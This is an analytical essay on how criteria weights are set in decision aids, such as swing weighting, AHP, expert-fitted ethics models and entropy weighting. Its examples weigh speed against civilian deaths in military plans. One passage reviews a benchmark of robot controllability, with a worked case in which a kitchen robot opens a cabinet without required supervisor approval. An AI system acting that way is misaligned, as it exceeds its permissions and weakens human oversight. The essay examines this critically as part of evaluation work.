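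Baron (2000) notes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that Keeney, in a 1992 book, called neglect of the range "the most common critical mistake". In the method that Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 textbook, people find specific changes on two criteria that they value equally. The textbook does not use the idea of importance at all.

Someone who already has weights that fit one range can work out the weights for another. The rule appears in Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, a study that the Pentagon's research agency paid for. When values rise in a straight line and the range of a criterion becomes T times as long, its weight w should become

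w′ = T·w / (T·w + 1 − w),

and the other weights should shrink or grow in proportion so that the total is still 1. If the staff cuts the scale for deaths from 0–20 to 0–10, T is 0.5, and the weight on civilian harm should fall from 0.2 to 0.11. Success should rise to 0.56 and speed to 0.33. An hour saved then offsets 1.25 deaths, as before.

So to keep valuing civilian lives as before, the staff must nearly halve the weight on civilian harm. That would be awkward to explain to anyone who thinks weights measure importance, and Monat suspects that this is one reason people resist adjusting them. Monat argues that when all the bridge designs being compared far exceed the safety standard, safety is still vitally important to the person deciding, and only the small differences in it become unimportant. Some analysts have argued instead that safety itself becomes unimportant in such a choice.

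### Experiments on range

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt taught 24 psychology students a standard weighting procedure and told them to take ranges into account. The students weighted six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for siting a natural gas plant. They then repeated both problems with the range changed on one criterion in each (break-ins per year for the apartments, environmental damage for the plant). Twenty students followed the instructions well enough to produce usable data, which gave 40 revised weights. Only 48 percent of the weights had moved in the right direction, about what coin tosses would have produced, and only one was correct.

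The required changes were mostly small, so the researchers then tested a larger one. They told 34 other students that an evaluator considered gas mileage twice as important as a car's weight, given the mileages available, and that every car's mileage had then doubled. The ratio of the importance weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1. Twenty-four students answered that the weights should not change, and five got the answer exactly right. The researchers made clear to another group that a change was necessary, but that group did no better. Most of those who gave a usable answer moved the weights in the wrong direction.

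Later researchers measured how much people adjust a weight when the range changes, using an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and obtained weights both by asking for ratios of importance directly and by inferring them with regression. Both methods produced too little adjustment, though regression did somewhat better. According to Monat's review, the index in their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, so people typically made about a third of the adjustment needed.

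Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods of eliciting weights in two experiments. In one problem, people weighed a starting salary between $25,000 and $35,000 against vacation, which ran from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in another. Doubling the range of vacation days should have doubled their weight relative to salary, but when Fischer asked for importance directly, the relative weight didn't rise. Across his results, the index of range sensitivity was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 when people compared the two ranges with each other, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they adjusted one range until it was worth the same as the other. The wording of the question evidently has a large effect on how well weights reflect ranges. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also found experimentally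 that direct ratings, along with the pairwise comparisons that many expert panels use, were significantly less sensitive to range than either of the last two methods Fischer tested.

Most of these subjects were students making imaginary choices, and professionals might be more careful. But the officers who tested the Army's 1978 planning aid made the same mistake until instruction and practice largely corrected it.

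It is less clear how much harm the mistake does. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights picked a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. Monat agrees that the error is often harmless, but says it matters when the options lie close together on a criterion with a large weight. In the car example, the weight on price should fall from 0.7 to 0.179 once the range is only $200. Someone who adjusted as well as Fischer's subjects did with the index at 0.62 would stop at 0.507, and the Cavalier would still rank first. The error could also matter for Plans A and B, because their values for success are close (0.90 and 0.85) and success carries half of the total weight.

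### Swing weighting

The usual remedy is swing weighting, which makes the range part of the question. The analyst asks the person to imagine an option that is as bad as possible on every criterion, and then to compare the improvements, or swings, from worst to best on each one.

For Plans A and B on local scales, the imaginary plan takes 18 hours, has a 0.85 chance of success and is expected to kill 8 noncombatants. The analyst asks the commander which she would improve first: the time from 18 hours to 6, the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.90, or the expected deaths from 8 to 1. Suppose she picks the deaths, so that swing is rated 100. She would improve the time next and rates that swing at 40, meaning that she values it two fifths as much. She rates the swing in success at 20. Dividing each rating by their sum, 160, gives the weights.

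| Swing | Rating | Weight | Plan that gets the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 8 to 1 | 100 | 0.625 | B |
| Time, 18 hours to 6 | 40 | 0.250 | A |
| Success, 0.85 to 0.90 | 20 | 0.125 | A |

Plan B wins by 0.625 to 0.375. Success has the smallest weight, which means only that five percentage points of it matter less to the commander than twelve hours or seven lives.

The same answers give very different weights on the original fixed scales. If seven deaths are worth 100 points, each death is worth 14.3 points and the full scale of 20 deaths is worth 286. The full 24 hours are worth 80 points, and the full range from certain failure to certain success is worth 400. The weights are then about 0.52 for success, 0.37 for civilian harm and 0.10 for speed, and Plan B still wins, 0.825 to 0.772. The conversion assumes that each death, hour and percentage point counts the same anywhere on its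 scale, which the commander might dispute. Her weight on success is four times as large as before, though her view of what success is worth hasn't changed.

Swing weighting is better than asking about importance, but judging by Fischer's 0.62, it still leaves much uncorrected. Monat had 42 students and staff at an American university weight the features of three cars priced within $200 of each other. Six gave swing weights that put the Cavalier ahead of the Saturn, which cost $100 more and was slightly better on mileage and style. The median weight on the $200 price range was 0.33 among people whose swing weights led to results Monat considered wrong, compared with 0.11 among the rest.

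Monat proposes still asking people about importance, but using wide fixed scales whose ends they consider terrible and excellent, because he thinks people already have some such range in mind when they call one thing more important than another. With this method, all 42 participants' scores put the Saturn ahead of the Cavalier. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because Monat decided in advance that the Saturn was the right answer. A buyer who would rather keep $100 than get one more mile per gallon and a little more style has not made an error.

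The proposal also moves the value judgment to the ends of the scale, where people differ a great deal. The price that participants considered terrible for a family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If one officer considers 20 deaths terrible and another considers 60 terrible, then with the same weight, each death lowers the second officer's score by only a third as much. Monat acknowledges that nobody has yet verified that people have these ranges in mind.

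A deeper difficulty for any method that asks people to value amounts of harm is that their valuations often rise much less than the amounts do. In a study that Baron cites, people said they would pay only about 20 percent more for a car safety device that reduced the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000. Morton and Fasolo report that people will likewise pay much the same to save 2,000 wild birds as to save 200,000. They attribute this to reliance on feeling, which doesn't grow in proportion to numbers. A commander could easily give a swing from 80 deaths to 1 much the same rating as a swing from 8 to 1, and a system that used her ratings would then give each death in the larger operation about a tenth of the weight it gave each death in the smaller one.

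Baron's most promising remedy is to show people where their answers are inconsistent and ask them to resolve the conflict. The commander's ratings imply that one expected death offsets about 4.3 hours, so an analyst can ask whether she would accept one more expected death to finish 4.3 hours sooner. If she wouldn't, at least one of her ratings is wrong, and she should revisit them. In earlier studies of how people value health states, Baron and colleagues found that participants raised no serious objections to such checks.

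The staff would also have to repeat the exercise, or at least recalculate the weights, whenever a new plan extended one of the local ranges. If they kept the commander's weights after adding Plan D, with its 80 expected deaths, her weight of 0.625 for deaths would cover a swing of 79 deaths instead of 7. Plan A would then beat Plan B by about 0.32, contrary to her ratings. Consistent answers can also be inhumane. A commander who rated the twelve hours at 100 and the seven deaths at 50 would get weights that put Plan A first, and those ratings could pass every check the analyst made.

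## Weights taken from expert judgment

A commander may not have time to repeat a weighting exercise for every new set of plans, so developers can collect expert judgments in advance and build the resulting weights into the software. Some developers ask experts to compare the criteria directly. Others ask experts to judge particular cases, then work out which weights would have produced those judgments.

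### Comparing criteria two at a time

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the early 1970s, is a widely used way to ask experts directly for their judgments. The expert compares the criteria in pairs and says which is more important and by how much, on a scale where 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. The even numbers are for judgments that fall in between. If the expert gives success a 3 against speed, speed automatically gets 1/3 against success.

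Suppose a commander gives success a 3 against speed and a 2 against civilian harm, and gives civilian harm a 3 against speed.

| | Success | Speed | Civilian harm | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.817 | **0.53** |
| Speed | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.481 | **0.14** |
| Civilian harm | 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 1.145 | **0.33** |

In AHP, the weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the positive numbers adding up to 1 that keep their proportions when the matrix multiplies them. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) describes an exact shortcut for three criteria, which is to multiply the three entries in each row, take the cube root of each product, and divide each root by the sum of the three roots. With the scaled values from the first example, the commander's weights put Plan B ahead of Plan A by 0.799 to 0.779.

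Her answers don't quite fit together. If success is twice as important as civilian harm, and civilian harm is three times as important as speed, then success should be six times as important as speed, and she said three. AHP measures such conflicts with the principal eigenvalue λ, which equals the number of criteria n when the answers fit perfectly and is larger when they don't. For three criteria, Thomas Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, gives the formula

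λ = 1 + d + 1/d, with d = (a·c/b)^(1/3),

where a, b and c are the entries for success against speed, success against civilian harm, and speed against civilian harm. Here they are 3, 2 and 1/3, so λ is 3.0536. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), or 0.0268. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for three-criterion matrices filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of 0.046. Saaty recommends a ratio below 0.05 for three criteria, so the commander narrowly passes.

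The check catches careless answers, but people can be consistent whatever their values are. If the commander had swapped speed and civilian harm in all her answers, the ratio would still be 0.046, and Plan A would win by 0.14. She also answered without knowing how many hours or deaths were at stake, so her weights are the kind of importance rating that swing weighting is meant to replace.

Saaty supports the method with tests on physical quantities. In one, two of his children, aged five and seven, compared the brightness of four chairs 9 to 28 yards from a light, and the weights computed from their answers were close to the values given by the inverse square law. This is decent evidence that people can express ratios by comparing things in pairs. It has less bearing on comparisons of deaths with hours, because no instrument can measure the correct ratio between them.

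AHP in its original form also allows rank reversal, as local scales do. R. W. Saaty regards this as a legitimate result of comparing options with one another and, when the order must not change, recommends scoring each option against a fixed standard instead. Its defenders were still answering critics on this point two decades later, for instance in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* by Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009).

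### Combining judges who disagree

When several people fill in the matrix, AHP combines their answers by taking the geometric mean of each entry. Thomas Saaty says that he and János Aczél proved in 1983 that no other rule keeps the group's answers reciprocal, so that if A is rated 3 against B, B is rated 1/3 against A. He also argues that the rule is not subject to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The theorem assumes that people only rank the options, whereas AHP also records how strongly they prefer one to another.

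Combining experts' weights can produce a judgment that none of them made. If one adviser rates civilian harm as five times as important as success and another rates success as five times as important as civilian harm, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1. The software would then treat the two as equally important, which both advisers reject.

R. W. Saaty describes another procedure for radical disagreements. The analyst solves the problem once with each disputed answer and keeps the one that makes the whole matrix most consistent. Suppose the commander's staff agreed with her other two answers but split over success against speed, with most saying 3 and one officer saying 6. The analyst would keep the 6, because it fits the other answers perfectly. This is a strange way to settle a disagreement about values, though it may be a sensible way to find a mistake.

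### The Metric of Evil

Experts may be able to judge which of two actions is worse even if they can't say how much weight each criterion should get. The US Army funded an attempt to derive weights from such judgments, which began with a 2009 proposal by Gregory Tackett for measuring the relative evil of military actions. Two research centres at the University of Alabama in Huntsville then developed the proposal into a model called the Metric of Evil. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) examines the model, which Reed had worked on.

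The model compares two courses of action and reports which is the lesser evil, defining evil as intentional or anticipatable harm. The user estimates 27 consequences of each action, including deaths, injuries and captures among friendly forces, enemies and noncombatants, people left homeless or unemployed, buildings destroyed, and treaties broken. The evil of an action is

E = Σ nᵢᴰ · mᵢᶠ · wᵢ

where n is the amount of a consequence, m depends on whether the actor intended it or merely foresaw it, and w is its weight. The exponent F controls how much intention matters. The exponent D controls how much the amount matters. With D at 1, eight deaths count eight times as much as one. With D at 0.5, they count only 2.8 times as much.

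To set the weights, the developers gave historical case studies to 35 experts. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers or Army civilians, and the rest were religious professionals or professors of subjects such as philosophy and history. The experts judged, for example, whether American actions in Afghanistan were more or less evil than the Taliban's, and they also compared actions from different conflicts. The developers then adjusted the weights until the model's agreement with the experts stopped improving.

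The best fit set D at 0.5 and gave 90 percent of the weight to noncombatant deaths, 7 percent to noncombatants captured or missing, and 3 percent to enemies captured or missing. Wounded noncombatants and friendly deaths got no weight. This is more likely a result of using only four historical cases, which many sets of 27 weights would have matched about equally well, than a reflection of the experts' values. Few of them can have believed that capturing a civilian is evil but wounding one is not. When the developers required every consequence to keep some weight, the weight on noncombatant deaths fell to 30 percent and the model's verdicts matched the experts' less often.

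Reed and Jones acknowledge that four cases and 35 experts can't support strong generalisations. One participant asked how many casualties could be justified in defence of capitalism, democracy or a warlord's power. The model could not weigh deaths against a cause, and the researchers decided to try again with principles instead of consequences.

### Four principles and six dilemmas

Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) present the new model in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*. They call it the Relative Ethical Violation (REV) model and declare no specific grant for it, although one of them worked for the Army Research Laboratory. For two courses of action A and B, the model computes

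ΔV = Σ (v_B − v_A) · w

over all the principles, where v is the extent to which an action violates a principle and w is the principle's weight. A positive total means that B is the worse violation, so the model should recommend A. (The printed rule has this the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.)

The researchers took candidate principles from four sources: the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, the standard principles of medical ethics, an American guide to the law of armed conflict, and just war theory as the Catholic Catechism presents it. They chose among them with a composite score of their own. A principle got one point for appearing in either of the first two sources and two points for each of the military ones, and it needed at least 4 points out of 6. Four principles qualified:

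- Not harming civilians (6 points).
- Proportionality (5), which here means not causing damage far in excess of what the aggressor caused.
- Necessity (4), meaning that the action is militarily necessary and peaceful attempts have failed.
- Prospect of success (4), meaning that the action isn't a lost cause.

If all four sources had counted equally and the cutoff had still been more than half of the maximum, "necessity" and "prospect of success" would both have been excluded. "Not harming combatants" got 2 points and wasn't included.

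The researchers then wrote six scenarios, one for each pair of principles. They based the scenarios on real events but named the countries after colours.

| Scenario and historical basis | First action, and what it violates | Second action, and what it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental warfare (US submarines against Japan, 1945) | End a blockade: not harming civilians | Continue it: necessity |
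| Border encroachment (Kashmir) | Ground assault: not harming civilians | Air strike: proportionality |
| Stabilization (Afghanistan) | Urban sweep: not harming civilians | Rural patrols: prospect of success |
| The archipelago (sinking of the General Belgrano, 1982) | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality |
| Last-ditch offensive (Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45) | Surrender unconditionally: necessity | Launch a counter-offensive: prospect of success |
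| Merchant crew recovery (the Mayaguez, 1975) | Military recovery: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success |

In the border scenario, enemy troops hold a village and its inhabitants. A ground assault would cause about 700 civilian and 65 combatant casualties. An air strike on a base across the border would harm no civilians, because the enemy has evacuated them, but would cause 5,000 combatant casualties and might escalate a conflict between two nuclear powers. Respondents judged one action clearly or somewhat ethically preferable, or said that neither was.

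The respondents did not see which principle each action was supposed to violate, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, the researchers labelled unconditional surrender a violation of necessity, though they had defined that principle as a restriction on military action. A respondent who objected to surrender for another reason, such as what the victors might do, would still have added to the weight on necessity.

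The researchers contacted more than 1,000 people directly and got 141 responses, from 51 military experts, 35 humanities experts and 55 others. Respondents classified themselves, and the humanities group was open to counsellors, social workers and religious leaders as well as people with advanced degrees. Respondents took an average of 17.5 minutes to judge all six scenarios.

To find the weights, the researchers tried all 625 combinations of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the four principles and compared the model's answers with the experts'. They then tested about 100 small random variations on the best combination. The final weights were 1.00 for not harming civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success.

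### What six dilemmas can reveal about four weights

These weights look much more precise than they are. Each scenario offers two actions, each of which violates one principle. If every violation counts in full, as the design seems to assume, the model recommends the action that violates the principle with the lower weight. With the fitted weights, that is the second action in every row of the table. Weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would give the same six answers, and so would 1.00, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The 625 combinations of weights produce at most 75 different sets of answers, and five of the combinations give the same answers as the final weights in every scenario.

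The survey can therefore support an order of priority among the principles, but it gives almost no information about how far apart they are. The zero for prospect of success shows only that this principle ranked last. Reed and colleagues suggest that future researchers might replace it with another principle, but the six answers don't show that experts are indifferent to hopeless attacks.

Scenarios in which one action commits two violations would have revealed more about the weights. Suppose one action harms civilians and the other violates both necessity and proportionality. Under the fitted weights, harming civilians is worse (1.00 against 0.90). Weights of 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 fit the six scenarios equally well, but they make the other action worse (1.25 against 1.00).

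In the fitted model, a full violation of the principle of not harming civilians outweighs full violations of the other three principles together, because their weights add up to only 0.90. This complicates one of the main findings of Reed and colleagues, who conclude that no principle, including that one, completely overshadowed the others.

The model also has no input for the number of people harmed other than the extent of a violation. If an analyst enters a violation only as present or absent, a ground assault that injures 7 civilians scores the same as one that injures 700. This is a weakness because the respondents saw the numbers and may well have relied on them.

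When the researchers refitted the Metric of Evil to the new survey, civilian casualties received 51 percent of the weight and the destruction of friendly utilities about 40 percent. In the best earlier fit, noncombatant deaths had 90 percent and friendly utilities had none. Such a large change probably reflects the choice of cases and respondents more than the ethics of destroying utilities.

### How far the experts agreed

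Reed and colleagues measured agreement with Goodman and Kruskal's γ, which is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1, and (1 + γ)/2 is the share of judgments that agree. Two judgments agreed if they favoured the same action or if both favoured neither. The researchers repeatedly split the 86 experts at random into halves, used one half as the standard, and compared everyone else with it.

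| Compared with the experts | γ | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| REV, fitted weights | −0.065 | 46.8% |
| Metric of Evil, refitted | −0.244 | 37.8% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 37.7% |
| All experts | −0.252 | 37.4% |
| All respondents | −0.256 | 37.2% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37.0% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36.4% |
| REV, civilians only | −0.378 | 31.1% |
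| REV, equal weights | −0.644 | 17.8% |

The experts agreed with one another about one percentage point more often than they agreed with random answers. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but they counted 1,000 random splits of the same 86 people as 1,000 observations in their test. Using more splits would make almost any difference significant, even though it would add no new opinions.

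The fitted model agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other, but this is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If 60 percent of experts prefer one action and 40 percent the other, a model that always picks the first will agree with 60 percent of them, while two experts chosen at random will agree only 52 percent of the time. Any model that gives the most popular answers will have this advantage, whether or not the answers are wise. The researchers also tested the model on the same six scenarios they had used to fit it, so the result doesn't show how it would do on others.

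The two variants at the bottom of the table scored low largely because of how the scenarios were built. With equal weights, every scenario is a tie and the model always answers "neither", so its 17.8 percent is roughly the share of experts who saw no difference. The civilians-only variant has no basis for choosing in the three scenarios that don't involve civilian harm, so its low score is poor evidence that experts care about more than civilians.

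The variants make it possible to estimate how the experts divided. About 47 percent of their judgments matched the fitted model, 18 percent favoured neither action, and 35 percent favoured the opposite action. If "neither" was about equally common in every scenario, about 44 percent of judgments in the three scenarios involving civilian harm favoured sparing the civilians and 38 percent favoured the action that harmed them. So the claim that civilian harm didn't overshadow everything else is true of the experts' judgments but not of the model fitted to them.

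With divisions like these, the fitted weights may represent the views of very few experts. If an expert's answers to the six scenarios were unrelated, only about one in a hundred experts would agree with the model on all six. The answers are probably related, so the figure should be higher, but Reed and colleagues don't report it. Fitting separate weights to the military and humanities experts, or to each respondent, would have shown whether the experts fell into distinct groups. A commander could learn more from hearing that a third of the experts would reject a plan than from a score that combines everyone's views.

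### Matching experts and being right

The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Metric of Evil* project page defines a rater as "accurate" to the extent that they agree with the experts, so the experts cannot be wrong as a group. In the last-ditch scenario, the fitted REV model recommends a counter-offensive with little prospect of success rather than surrender. Most of the experts may have preferred that, but it doesn't follow that a commander ought to send soldiers into such a battle.

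Reed and Jones defend using experts mainly on the ground that there is no better standard. No equation, dataset or body of precedent settles which of two military actions is worse, and a group offers a broader view than one person. They also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that simple weighted sums often outperform human judges. They see the Metric of Evil as one input among several, and think it might prompt analysts to reconsider a plan or notice a harm they had overlooked. This is a reasonable defence of the metric as a prompt, since the Army's 1978 checklist had no criterion for civilians and even badly fitted weights might have drawn a staff's attention to them.

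Taking weights from expert judgment gives only limited support to a verdict, as Reed and Jones recognise. The lesser of two evils may still be impermissible, and the Metric of Evil has no way to indicate that a commander should look for a third option. Its weights represent one group's morality, and the developers meant it to support American operations. It omits whatever is hard to quantify, including political context. Some of the experts found its definition of evil difficult to work with and substituted their own, so it's unclear what the fitted model measures. Users must also decide whether a treaty violation is "major" or "minor", and someone who wants a particular result can choose the label that favours it.

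Reed and Jones consider the model's inability to explain its answers especially morally significant. Without an explanation, commanders would have no reason to trust the model if they doubted it and no way to spot a mistake if they believed it. The developers also prevented users from changing the weights. This stops a staff from adjusting them to justify a plan it already favours, a danger that Reed and colleagues raise for the REV model too. But a commander who disagrees with the weights can only ignore the result.

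The project page makes the stronger claim that a model of evil is "viable and practical". According to Reed and Jones, the developers had built prototype software but declined to call the metric suitable for practical use. One reason for caution was that users of a tool Reed had helped build for nurse managers tended to take a simple red or green display as certain. Reed and Jones had no tested way to prevent this.

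## Equal weights and weights computed from data

When experts disagree, a developer may prefer not to ask anyone for weights, and instead give every criterion the same weight or compute the weights from the data with a formula. Nobody then has to say how many hours should count as much as one death, but the score still contains a trade-off rate between hours and deaths.

### Equal weights

Most composite indicators have equal weights, according to the OECD handbook. If the staff comparing Plans A and B used equal weights, success, speed and civilian harm would each get 1/3, and Plan A would win by 0.750 to 0.683. Each hour saved would add 1/72 to the score and each expected death avoided would add 1/60, so an hour would offset 0.83 deaths. That rate comes entirely from the lengths of the two scales, so halving the length of the death scale would halve the rate even though the weights would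 still be equal.

*Step 5* (Kovacic, 2021), a set of training slides for people who build indices at the European Commission, lists the usual reasons for equal weights. They are simple and easy to explain, they suit cases where nobody knows how important each element is or the interested parties can't agree, and the statistical alternatives have their own problems. These are decent reasons, but the choice is still a value judgment. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) surveys eight ways of setting weights and classes equal weights as normative, along with weights from expert opinion.

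The effect of equal weights also depends on how finely someone has divided the criteria. Suppose the staff replaces civilian harm with three criteria (deaths, injuries and people driven from their homes) and each plan gets the same scaled value on all three. Each of the five criteria now has a weight of 0.2, so civilian harm counts three times as much as speed, where before it counted the same. The staff could equally well have split speed into time to prepare, time to arrive and time to finish.

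| Criteria, all with equal weights | Total weight on speed | Total weight on civilian harm | Plan A | Plan B | Deaths offset by one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, speed, civilian harm | 0.33 | 0.33 | **0.750** | 0.683 | 0.83 |
| Civilian harm split into three | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.690 | **0.790** | 0.28 |
| Speed split into three | 0.60 | 0.20 | **0.750** | 0.510 | 2.50 |

Analysts often check for this kind of double counting by seeing which criteria rise and fall together. The OECD handbook warns that correlation alone can't show whether two criteria measure the same thing. In one index of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they might still be separate aspects of the subject. Deaths and injuries also usually rise and fall together, but whether an injured civilian is a further harm or only another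 sign of the same one is a moral question.

### A "neutral default" in a robot benchmark

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether robots stay under control while they carry out tasks. It has 18 metrics in four families. Three cover whether a robot uses only the capabilities it is permitted to use, four cover recovery from failures, five cover safety after software upgrades, and six cover accountability, including human override and record-keeping. The composite score is the average of the four family averages.

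Qin and colleagues count 22 free parameters in this score, one for each metric and one for each family, and acknowledge that they haven't calibrated these empirically. They defend equal weighting as a "neutral default" that doesn't favour any dimension in advance, and note that experts can define other profiles for particular uses. They add that the benchmark reports separate scores alongside the composite, so readers who dispute the weights can still interpret the results. They also recommend recalculating rankings under at least three sets of weights and flagging any change in order.

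The claim of neutrality is the weakest of these. The families have equal weight but differ in size, so each permissions metric carries 1/12 of the composite score and each accountability metric 1/24. Giving all 18 metrics the same weight would instead have given accountability a third of the total and permissions a sixth. Both versions are equal weighting, but the choice between them determines whether accountability counts the same as permissions or twice as much.

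The weights also determine how much breaking a rule lowers the composite score. In a worked example, a kitchen robot looking for a mug opens a cabinet without the required supervisor's approval. Its permissions score falls to 0.58, while a robot that asks first gets 1.00. With a family weight of 0.25, the difference lowers the composite score by about 0.10. A robot could make up that loss by doing better on record-keeping, although one of the benchmark's design principles is that bad events should not be "averaged away".

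Qin and colleagues ran four simulated systems through 125 scenarios. A planner with an added layer of rule-checking scored highest, at 0.944, and the other systems scored 0.723, 0.636 and 0.577. The order was the same under all three sets of weights they tried. The top system led on every family except recovery, where it trailed by 0.003. Recovery would have needed more than 97 percent of the weight to change the winner, so a reader can trust the first place without settling the weights. However, this result depends on one system being better at nearly everything, and buyers often face closer choices.

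Recovery also shows how equal weights can have unequal effects. All four systems scored at least 0.997 on it, so a quarter of the composite score barely distinguished them. Qin and colleagues attribute this to scenarios that did not test recovery hard enough.

### Principal components

*Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) contains the common complaint that weights based on the opinions of researchers or survey respondents are arbitrary. Weights computed from data seem to avoid this problem, since anyone who applies the same formula to the same data will get the same weights.

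Principal components analysis is one such method. The analyst converts every criterion to standard scores, so that all have the same spread. Software then finds the weighted combination of criteria that varies most across the options, with the squares of the coefficients fixed to add up to 1. This combination is the first principal component, and each criterion's correlation with it is called a loading. In the simplest version of the method, the analyst gets the weights by dividing each loading by the sum of all the loadings.

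Kovacic applies this method to the European Skills Index, which rates countries on developing skills, getting people into work, and matching skills to jobs. The loadings are 0.88, 0.84 and 0.51, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.23. Skills matching gets the smallest weight because it is the least correlated with the other two. Kovacic warns that the method "punishes" weakly correlated indicators even when they are conceptually very important. Kovacic also shows adjusted weights for the same index that give matching the largest weight, 0.40, and the other two 0.30 each.

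The results could be much worse for military plans. If success and speed rose and fell together while civilian harm was unrelated to either, civilian harm would get a weight of zero. If faster plans tended to kill more people, the loading for avoiding deaths could be negative, and a score that used it as a weight would rise with the number of deaths. The OECD handbook squares the loadings in its example, which removes minus signs, but a squared loading still measures only how closely a criterion varies with the others.

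The handbook describes these weights as a correction for overlapping information, not a measure of importance, and says the method can't produce weights if the criteria are uncorrelated. The analyst also has a good deal of discretion. In the handbook's example, an index of countries' technological achievement, the indicator for university education gets a weight of 0.16 with principal components and 0.02 with another standard method of extracting factors.

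### Entropy weighting

Entropy, in information theory, is a measure of how evenly a total is spread. In the usual form of entropy weighting, the analyst takes one criterion at a time and divides each option's scaled value by the sum for all the options, which gives shares p that add up to 1. With M options, the entropy is

E = −Σ p·log p / log M.

E equals 1 when all the options score the same on a criterion and falls as their scores diverge. The analyst then sets each criterion's weight in proportion to 1 − E, so criteria on which the options differ more get larger weights. The table shows the result for Plans A and B.

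| Criterion | Plan A's share | Plan B's share | E | 1 − E | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.514 | 0.486 | 0.9994 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| Speed | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.8113 | 0.1887 | 0.8335 |
| Civilian harm | 0.387 | 0.613 | 0.9629 | 0.0371 | 0.1639 |

Speed gets five sixths of the weight because the plans' scaled values differ most on it. An hour saved now offsets 4.2 expected deaths, up from 1.25 under the staff's original weights. Nobody had to express an opinion to get this figure, but it is hard to see why anyone should accept it, since a large difference in speed between the plans doesn't make an hour more valuable.

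Decancq and Lugo see a fundamental problem with weights computed from data alone, citing David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They concede that weights based on people's values also have a problem, because somebody must decide whose values to use. A formula avoids that decision, but its weights may not match anyone's values.

### Computed weights for ethical criteria in war

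Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, use entropy to weight ethical measures in military decisions. The US Department of Defense partly funded their work, which concerns simulations that test AI systems in far more situations than people could judge one by one. A commander would approve the ethical measures before the simulation, software would compute the weights, and the commander would choose from a few options after the simulation. They add that an autonomous weapon could use the same approach to derive weights itself before deciding whether to fire.

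Their premise is that a criterion whose results vary more across simulated situations carries more information and deserves more weight. (They describe classic entropy weighting as giving less weight to criteria that vary more, which is the reverse of the usual formula.) They write that casualties that stay high in every scenario have low variance and "should be given less weight".

This would do no harm if every plan killed about the same number of people, but Akay and colleagues look at variation across situations for one option at a time. Deaths would therefore count less against a plan that caused them more consistently. Suppose Plan A killed 8 noncombatants in every simulated situation and Plan B killed 1. Neither number would vary, so on this premise deaths would get almost no weight, and the difference of seven deaths would barely affect the comparison.

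In their example, an autonomous weapon on patrol meets an enemy armoured formation. The researchers compare two scenarios to see which is more favourable for using the weapon. They score each on force protection, which stands for military advantage, and on proportionality, where a higher value means the weapon is more likely to have permission to engage. They had no real simulation, so they sampled 1,200 values from a distribution. An expert also supplied a prior for how each criterion's variance would divide between the scenarios.

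| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: average (variance) | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2: average (variance) | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |
| Scenario 1: share of variance (expert's prior) | 0.74 (0.7) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Scenario 2: share of variance (expert's prior) | 0.26 (0.3) | 0.8 (0.9) |

They computed weights from these numbers by three methods and multiplied them by the averages to score the scenarios.

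| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information contents | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Information gain, with the expert's prior | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Information gain, from data only | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

Scenario 2 ranks first if proportionality has a weight above 7/13, or about 0.54, and Scenario 1 ranks first if the weight is lower. The choice of formula therefore determines where to use the weapon, but none of the formulas measures how much proportionality matters.

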